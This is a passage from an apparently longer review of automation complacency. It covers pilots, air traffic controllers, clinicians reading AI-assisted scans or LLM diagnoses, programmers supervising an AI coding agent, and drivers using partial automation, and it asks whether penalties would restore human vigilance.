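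On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had just broken a rule they knew and agreed with, which looks like a violation by Reason's definition, except that they don't seem to have known they were breaking it. About 67% of them remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had not shown any.

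This false memory matters for penalties because a pilot who believes they have confirmed a fire thinks they have already done what the penalty is meant to make them do. Fear of punishment might still have led them to look harder at the start. The pilots may instead have seen nothing at the time and supplied the memory later, when a questionnaire asked them to account for their decision. In that case, they may have known briefly that they were acting on one warning alone. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and an accident investigator who interviews a surviving pilot will have the same problem.

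In an experiment on aircraft icing published in 2001, Sarter and Schroeder found that the form of advice affects how much harm it does when it is wrong. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require partly opposite responses, and the pilot has little time to decide which it is. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. A third had no aid, a third had a display that showed where the ice was, and a third had a display that gave commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was greater with the command display. A pilot who learns only where the ice is still has to think about the response, which leaves some chance of noticing that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should.

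Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers in 2005 with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers detected conflicts better and had a lighter mental workload when the aid worked. But when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to catch it than when they had no aid. This contrasts with the results for Thackray and Touchstone's students, who did similar work but were far less skilled. The controllers, however, also had to keep up with the other duties of a busy sector, while the students could give the radar screen their full attention.

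Some evidence suggests that people use advice more carefully than these results imply. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* models how 24 people decided whether pairs of aircraft would come too close, over 2,400 decisions each, either unaided or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. In the model, a form of self-control lets people gain from the advice while limiting its misuse. But the participants were prompted for each decision, whereas a pilot monitoring an autopilot has to think to check it before making any judgement.

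### Where the attention goes

The findings so far fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which competing tasks draw attention away from the automated one. When people neglect a joystick task, they can see their performance get worse immediately, whereas an automated task looks the same whether or not they watch it, until it fails.

Metzger and Parasuraman's eye tracking supports this. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than controllers working without the aid. A penalty could in principle reduce this kind of neglect, since people can choose to look more often and software can record whether they do.

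People can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. In 1997 Duley and colleagues changed the layout of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery so that the gauges lay on top of the tracking task. Participants who kept their eyes on the target were now looking at the gauges too, yet they still missed the automation's failures. A camera that checks the direction of a driver's or pilot's gaze would have recorded them as attentive, so a penalty based on that camera would not have applied to them.

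Thackray and Touchstone's data hint at how this happens. Besides the pairs of aircraft, their students had to spot three Xs that sometimes replaced an aircraft's altitude. They found the Xs about as fast at the end of two hours as at the start, so they must have kept scanning the screen. But the students without the aid took 30 seconds on average to find a pair in the second hour, up from 20 in the first. The Xs were visible at a glance, but to find a pair a student had to compare the altitudes of several aircraft, and tiredness had slowed this comparison much more than the scanning.

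Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that most errors of judgement in modern cockpits come from failing to notice that one indicator doesn't fit with the rest. In a crash near Strasbourg, the pilots of an Airbus A320 apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which their setting of "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountainside several miles short of the airport. The number on the panel was accurate and didn't look alarming by itself, so the pilots could have detected the error only by considering it together with the mode and the rate of descent.

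Mosier recommends that pilots move from intuition towards analysis, checking step by step whether the indicators agree. This is slow and tiring, and pilots have to do it repeatedly even though the indicators nearly always agree. Fear of penalties seems unlikely to keep anyone doing it for a whole career.

### The first failure and what people learn from it

People are worst at catching the first failure. After noticing one, they usually monitor more closely, at least for a while. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. Thackray and Touchstone's results show something like it, even though the aid hardly affected how many pairs the students found. Students with the aid took twice as long as the others to find the first pair it missed, but for the second the difference was only about two seconds (26 against 24), which was not statistically significant.

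But people can learn only from failures they notice. In the experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues, people with a constant routine encountered plenty of failures and still missed two-thirds of them. A pointer that strays and then returns to the middle leaves no trace, so someone who missed it doesn't know that anything went wrong. This may be why practice alone does not cure complacency. People who spend more hours with a reliable tool mostly see more evidence that it works, and they miss the few exceptions.

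Trainers can expose people to automation failures. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Only some of them experienced rare failures of the aid during training. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. People who had experienced failures looked up significantly more, although most still looked up too little for a full check. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who had checked least.

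This result matters for the comparison with penalties, because trainees who remember seeing the aid make a mistake have a reason to check it even if nobody threatens them. In the model of the previous section, the training raises their estimate of e, which also makes a penalty of any given size more effective. It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. If it fades after some weeks without an error by the aid, an airline or a hospital would have to repeat the training regularly or insert false cases into ordinary work, as happens in some inspection jobs.

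All of these experiments use tools that fail far more often than most real ones. In the 1993 study, even the better routine missed about 12% of faults, so participants met a failure every few minutes. An autopilot or a drug-dispensing machine may go for months without failing. Since people miss more when failures are rare and come late, complacency is probably worse in real work than in the laboratory. But the experiments may also exaggerate complacency, because a missed gauge hurts nobody and the researchers' count makes a participant who sensibly concentrates on the joystick look complacent. Moray and Inagaki say that a charge of complacency requires establishing how often people should have looked, and few of the studies do this.

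The high failure rates also limit what we could learn from a laboratory test of penalties. Under the threshold model, the penalty must be 1,200 times as large for a tool that fails once in 10,000 uses as for one that fails 12% of the time. An experiment in which a modest fine restored vigilance would therefore be rather weak evidence of how such a fine would work on a flight deck.

### People supervising AI

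Studies of AI at work use longer and more varied tasks. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with the help of AI, some with a better AI than others. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, more often simply accepted its recommendation, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. The threshold model allows this reversal when people check either everything or nothing. The more experienced recruiters drove the effect, so professional skill did not protect against it. The recruiters seem to have been saving effort, like the participants in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite.

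Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people supervising an AI agent that writes software. Thirty-six participants, most with intermediate programming skills, used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions, so participants knew that code could pass and still be wrong.

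Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with usable results. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and less than 6 on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. This agrees with the older finding that practice with a tool does not by itself make people better at supervising it.

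The study has no group that wrote the code by hand or reviewed a colleague's work, so it can't show how many errors people missed because of the AI. Some errors were just hard to find. Participants fixed 75% of the errors in one task and 8% in another.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure may have made participants more alert only until the agent's next success. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed the error in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. However, those 11 cases come from only six people, and there was no overall difference between hidden errors that came before a visible failure (39% fixed) and those that came after one (40%).

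Telling people about their own misses may work better. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three tasks, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group, and some of the rise could be due to familiarity with the tasks. Participants seem to have checked better afterward, though their confidence hardly changed.

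Participants who fixed a hidden error went without typing for an average of 62% of the time, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because those who fixed it were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show who was checking properly. An employer who wanted to punish careless supervision would therefore have trouble spotting it in the records, and one who judged diligence by on-screen activity might well penalise the wrong people.

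Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. An undergraduate called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others skipped checks on work that didn't matter much and took more care when it did, which is roughly the right approach under the threshold model. But a graduate student said that when they were really busy, they might not notice that they had stopped thinking about the output. A penalty could give the undergraduate a reason to be more disciplined, but the graduate student would have to remember it when they were too busy to notice what they were doing.

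## Reader studies and trials with doctors

Researchers use reader studies to test how clinicians cope with a fallible tool. The clinicians judge old hospital scans with and without the tool's output, and a biopsy or later scan has already shown whether each patient had the disease. The researchers choose the cases so that the tool gets an unusually large share of them wrong. These studies often report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears.

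### Cancers the tool did not mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study of a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Readers in breast screening decide whether to recall a woman for more tests, and the marks are meant to stop them overlooking something. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the program's marks on paper beside the films. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the program had missed 20 of these, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. Nineteen other readers judged the same films without the program.

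| Type of case | Correct without the program | Correct with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, marked | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 88% | 94% |

False marks on healthy breasts did no measurable harm. The program placed about two marks on an average case, so readers were used to dismissing them. The absence of marks was more informative. All 20 readers had taken part in an earlier trial, in which only one or two of the unmarked cases in each set of 60 were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately did not tell the readers about the change. Readers who assumed that an unmarked film was probably healthy were following a rule that had worked well before.

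Alberdi and colleagues recruited the unaided group only after the results from the group with the program had surprised them, so they could not assign readers at random. But the group with the program included twice as many radiologists (12 against 6), which should have helped it. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on film. Excluding those, readers detected 54% of unmarked cancers without the program and 33% with it. Readers with the program also recalled fewer women of every type, healthy or ill, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance would not explain why the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones.

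Readers may have searched the unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because it was not marked. The threat of a penalty might make a reader search for longer, but it might not help one who has already found a shadow and judged it harmless, because that reader believes the job is done.

An eye-tracking study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the second explanation. Ten readers from Britain's NHS judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Yet their eyes settled on the image almost as often as before, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. They seem to have kept looking but judged what they saw differently, although this measure doesn't show whether they looked at the tumour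 itself. AuntMinnie's trade report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, adds that readers typically spent 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

These readers had no task besides reading mammograms, so competing tasks can't fully explain complacency. The tool can influence how a reader interprets a faint shadow on a mammogram, whereas the stray pointers in Parasuraman's experiments were obvious to anyone who looked at them.

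### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Some tools propose an answer instead of marking a place on the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

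The fall is large, but it is unknown how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. The researchers acknowledged that they had no unaided comparison, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

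Language models write fluently, which may make their advice more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and for half of the physicians the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations. The group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on each. The training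 didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores, but the trial can't show whether it reduced their effect, because every participant had taken the course.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy in a similar trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined three language models' verdicts on the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. Unlike a threat of punishment, the traffic light helped physicians identify which advice to doubt.

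Both trials used planted errors at a rate of 50%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead studied errors the AI made on its own. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. They answered alone first, then saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers, but it fell from 52% to 34% where the AI was wrong.

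The physicians also had to judge whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians who found no supporting passage kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions, while those who found at least one kept it in only 8 of 23. A penalty for failing to check would not have applied to this second group, because they had read the evidence and, in most cases, been persuaded by it to accept a wrong answer. But the numbers are small, and physicians who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have been more willing to call a passage supportive.

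### The error rate at which a tool stops helping

Suppose right advice raises a user's accuracy by g on average and wrong advice lowers it by l. If the tool errs with probability e, it changes overall accuracy by

(1 − e) × g − e × l,

which is zero when e = g/(g + l).

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when the AI was right, the physicians went from 473 correct answers to 577 out of 644, a gain of 16.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, they went from 48 to 31 out of 92, a loss of 18.5 points. The AI would therefore stop improving the physicians' overall accuracy if its error rate reached 16.1/(16.1 + 18.5), or about 47%, nearly four times its actual rate.

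The AI's mistakes tended to fall on questions that were also hard for the physicians, so the physicians had less accuracy to lose. If the mistakes had fallen on questions of average difficulty, and physicians given wrong advice still got 34% right, the break-even rate would drop from 47% to about 34%. If instead each error that the AI introduced did five times as much damage as one it corrected, the break-even rate would drop from 47% to about 15%, barely above the AI's actual error rate.

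The break-even error rate varies among users. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, so the AI would have helped until it erred about 74% of the time. Among the students in the study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6, for a break-even rate of about 58%.

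All of these rates depend on how doctors use a tool as well as on the tool itself. Doctors who saw an AI fail half the time would presumably stop deferring to it, which would reduce l and raise the break-even rate. Chanda and colleagues also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering rather than from the AI.

As with Skitka's students, a penalty that discouraged these physicians from using the tool would have made them less accurate. They would have kept the 17 correct answers they lost by using it, but missed the 104 they gained.

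### Net benefit in large trials

Reader studies exaggerate how often tools fail, so evidence on the tools' net effect has to come from ordinary patients. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two people read each mammogram. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

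Readers with AI support could detect more cancers overall and still clear some that the AI failed to flag. Some of those missed cancers would be found between screening rounds, as interval cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that AI support led readers to miss more cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

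Programs that highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, have also helped doctors in trials. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients examined with such a program and 40.4% of those examined without one. In another, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

These results include the effects of any complacency the tools caused. There may have been some, because a careful reader might have caught some of the cancers that the AI-supported readers missed. A hospital that punished those readers for each missed cancer would be punishing them even though their screening programme misses fewer cancers overall than the old one did.

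AI has a weaker record when it helps with a whole diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians must often have failed to get good advice from it or to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the gullet, found that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, so doctors can trust a tool too little as well as too much.

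### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Experience partly protected the radiologists in Dratsch's study. It protected physicians more in a *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026 with nearly 800 participants, which Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises. When AI gave wrong advice about skin conditions with a fluent explanation, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chanda and colleagues, whose physicians mostly had specialist experience in skin disease and still lost 18.5 points. Cited passages may persuade doctors more than a plain-language explanation does, but neither study tested that.

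A reanalysis of the earlier British mammography trial points the other way. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) used data from 50 readers who had each judged 180 cases with and without the marking program. The original analysis had found no average effect. But with the program, the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity to the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six best readers' sensitivity to the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points. The program had marked most of the easier cancers, which strong readers would find anyway, and tended to miss the harder ones, which only strong readers would have found without it. The researchers defined these groups after seeing the data, and the strongest group had only six readers, so the result needs repeating. It does suggest that an average effect near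 zero can hide a loss of accuracy among the readers whose judgement is most valuable.

The order of work also matters. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing a program's marks together with the image and showing them only after people had searched the image themselves. Searching first reduced misses without adding false alarms. In the *Nature Medicine* study, physicians likewise deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Alberdi's readers were told to examine the films before the marks, but nothing enforced the sequence. Software can enforce it without any threat of penalty, by withholding the tool's output until the doctor has recorded an opinion. Doctors can still defer to the tool afterwards. The physicians in Chanda's study had to commit to an answer first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48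 correct answers that the AI contradicted.

Warnings have mixed results. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), a mild statement about the program's drawbacks had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger warning with stronger instructions reduced it. This is somewhat encouraging for penalties, because it shows that a forceful message can work where a mild one fails. However, the warning was about the tool's errors, not the consequences for anyone who missed them.

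*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more to a tool when its output is harder to verify, as the threshold model predicts. The evidence on workload is weaker. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, lists extended shifts and difficult cases among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance, but the trial did not vary either of them.

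Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce and mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, despite the risk of harming patients and being sued for malpractice, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and found no sign that the doctors who had help copied the chatbot's assessments. However, a chatbot can influence a doctor's judgement without the doctor copying its text.

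### Lost vigilance and lost skill

A doctor who has lost vigilance could find the cancer but, because the tool is there, doesn't search properly or doesn't take a doubtful sign seriously, whereas a doctor who has lost skill can't find it even when trying hard. The threat of a penalty might restore effort, but lost skill comes back only with practice.

Switching the tool off is the obvious way to tell complacency from loss of skill. Taib's readers had caught many of the same cancers unaided only six weeks before they missed them with the AI, so loss of skill is very unlikely to explain the misses. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues looked for a decline that persists when the tool is off. As Sánchez describes it, they examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their four centres began using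 it routinely. The share in which the endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This study's design can't establish that AI erodes doctors' skill, though many people have read it as proof. The researchers compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients, season or workload may have differed. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% from before its introduction. In the randomised trials, similar programs raised detection by 9 to 14 points. Either the endoscopists had declined so far that the AI only partly made up for it, or something else changed between the two periods.

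Even if the AI did cause the decline, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but lost the habit of using it. Someone who has worked for weeks with a program that points out growths may search less actively on a day without it. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, the figure eWeek gives. To find out whether skill or effort had declined, researchers could give the same endoscopists recorded examinations with known growths and a good reason to find them. If detection returned to its old level at once, the problem would be effort, and accountability might help. If it stayed low, the problem would be lost skill, which punishing doctors for missed growths would not restore, and the centres would have to schedule regular examinations without the AI.

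## Simulator tests and road observation of drivers

Partial driving automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. This is Level 2 on the engineers' scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes the driver's role as changing from operating the car to supervising it. Unlike a radiologist who relies on a tool but still has to examine each scan and record a verdict, the driver may not have to act for an hour and then have only seconds to notice that the car has made a mistake.

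Supervising an automated car removes feedback that helps keep an ordinary driver attentive. Someone who looks at a phone while steering by hand soon drifts out of the lane and has to look up. If the car is holding the lane, the same glance has no visible effect, much like neglecting the automated gauges in Parasuraman's experiments. The automation's failures can also be hard to anticipate. The safety researchers Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins read the owner's manuals of several cars, and the Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers* lists some of the limitations they found. A collision warning may not detect pedestrians below a certain height, and cruise control may start following a car in another lane on a bend.

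These systems work best on highways, where little happens to keep a driver alert. *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on drivers' vigilance, describes such roads as monotonous, with light to moderate traffic, limited scenery and few events that need a response.

### Simulated drives

In 1999, de Waard and colleagues tested 20 people in a simulator of an automated highway, on which cars drove themselves in convoys. In one drive, the automation failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 0.1 metres behind the vehicle in front. Only half did. Drivers rated this situation the riskiest in the experiment, so they don't seem to have thought it harmless. But the automated highway gave them a more passive role than today's systems do, and some may have been waiting for the car to correct the problem.

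In a later experiment, described in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) told drivers to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning and reacted more slowly. They found the task demanding and stressful, and had trouble staying engaged. This fits poorly with the view that complacent people are making little effort. A penalty gives people a reason to try harder, but these drivers already felt they were working hard.

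A second 40-minute study by the same group tested 60 drivers. The hazards were vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions or intruding into the driver's lane. Electronics360 reports that accuracy declined by 7% to 21% during the drive. The drivers didn't have to steer, brake or accelerate, so competing tasks can't account for the decline.

Driving by hand for 40 minutes is also tiring, so the decline might have little to do with automation. *Mind the road* describes a simulator experiment that compared manual driving with partial automation. Neither the time spent driving nor the use of automation had a significant overall effect on reaction times, but reactions slowed slightly over time with partial automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* found a larger effect in people following their usual sleep schedules.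 When they supervised a self-driving car instead of driving, they felt sleepier, reacted more slowly, had more lapses of attention and more often drifted involuntarily into sleep.

A penalty can't stop a driver from falling asleep, but it might persuade a tired driver to steer by hand or stop for a rest, if the driver knows that supervising the automation makes people sleepier than driving does.

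Simulator tests may miss the most common problem on real roads, which is drivers choosing to do something other than watch for hazards. A participant who has agreed to watch for 40 minutes will usually do so, while a commuter in the third week with a new car may eat breakfast instead. Laboratory measures are also hard to use in real traffic. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, noted that detection tasks had not yet been proven to measure vigilance accurately during partially automated driving on the road.

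### A month with a self-steering Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to film drivers over several weeks. The researchers lent volunteers cars with partial automation and asked them to drive as usual.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) counted drivers as disengaged when they used electronics or had both hands off the wheel. The key result came from ten people who drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that at first they disengaged about as often with the system as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to disengage with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start.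 The lead researcher, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020), said they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with the system as when driving manually.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues then analysed 29 drivers in three groups over about 8,600 miles of highway driving in *Rinse and repeat* (2024). Analysts used video to record when drivers handled a phone, used the car's controls or screen, ate, drank, groomed themselves or reached for things. The table shows the share of driving time these activities took up.

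| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it for two weeks, and then less careful. The threshold model predicts this pattern for people who start out unsure of a tool and then see it work. The pattern also suggests that a short test drive would have given a misleadingly good impression of the system.

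However, the later figures for these two groups rest on very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, group A used Pilot Assist for 1.0 hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours. The 24.7% for group B therefore represents about nine minutes of distraction, which one or two long episodes could account for. Weighted by driving time, the monthly averages for group A are about 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and those for group B are 11% and 12%. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but for groups A and B this is true only of the second half of the month.

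The evidence from group C is stronger because its drivers used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, and from the start they were distracted for about a third of the time they used it. Unlike the other groups, the researchers recruited this one from people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways, and its training emphasised the benefits of the system. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the journal version of the study, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that spending a lot of time on roads where the system performs well may have led these drivers to become distracted sooner.

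Volvo had also updated the car's software. A 2017 update, between groups A and B, kept the automatic steering on in more places. A 2018 update, before group C, made the warnings to hold the wheel more forceful, with a symbol that turned from amber to red and increasingly urgent tones. Group C, which had the most forceful warnings, was the most distracted. Too much else differed between the groups for this to be a fair test of the warnings, but there is no sign here that they kept drivers' attention on the road.

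These comparisons don't prove that Pilot Assist caused the distraction, because drivers chose when to turn it on. Someone who wants to eat, for example, has a good reason to turn it on first. The analysis also left out video that was too dark to read, including some night driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of 48 people, found that drivers detected hazards significantly later after dark, so the excluded video may include some of the most dangerous driving.

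### Reminders and lockouts as penalties

A car with partial automation can penalise its driver for inattention before any crash, fine or criminal charge. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how drivers responded to such penalties in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. Fourteen people who had never used such a system drove the car for a month and covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

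Autopilot checked drivers' attention with a sensor in the steering wheel, which could detect slight turning of the wheel but not whether the driver was looking at the road. If it detected no turning force for a while, the screen showed a small grey symbol of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. This first reminder was silent and lasted up to about 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel a quarter of a mile. If the driver did nothing, the symbol turned red and the car began to beep. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

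These penalties fit what deterrence theorists recommend. They are small, but they follow within seconds and are almost certain, because the sensor keeps monitoring drivers even when they behave well. They also apply whether or not the automation makes a mistake.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
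| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers clearly responded, as the number of escalated reminders per 1,000 miles fell by 64% and lockouts almost disappeared. But silent reminders became 26% more common, and drivers increasingly had both hands off the wheel when one began. They had learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how little they had to do to end a reminder. Nudging the wheel was usually enough, and in 126 cases the driver used a knee or another part of the body. By week 4, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

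Drivers did not watch the road more after a silent reminder than before it. They looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time in the 10 seconds before the reminder and 74% in the 10 seconds afterwards. During the reminder this fell to 56%, because they were looking at the screen. Drivers of hands-free cars may do something similar when the automation switches itself off. *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023) suggests that they are then searching for information about what the system is doing. A warning on a screen can thus draw drivers' eyes away from the road when they should be watching it.

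Around silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only during reminders and in the 10 seconds on either side, so these figures may not hold for the rest of the drive. They also could not code glances in about a third of cases, for instance when the driver wore dark glasses.

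This result is consistent with the threshold model. Watching the road continuously takes real effort for a bored driver, while nudging the wheel takes almost none. Since both prevent the penalty, a driver who cares mainly about the penalty will choose the nudge. A reminder may even encourage inattention, because a driver who trusts the car to give a warning has less need to remember to look up. A heavier penalty would make drivers nudge the wheel more punctually, but nudging would still be enough to prevent it.

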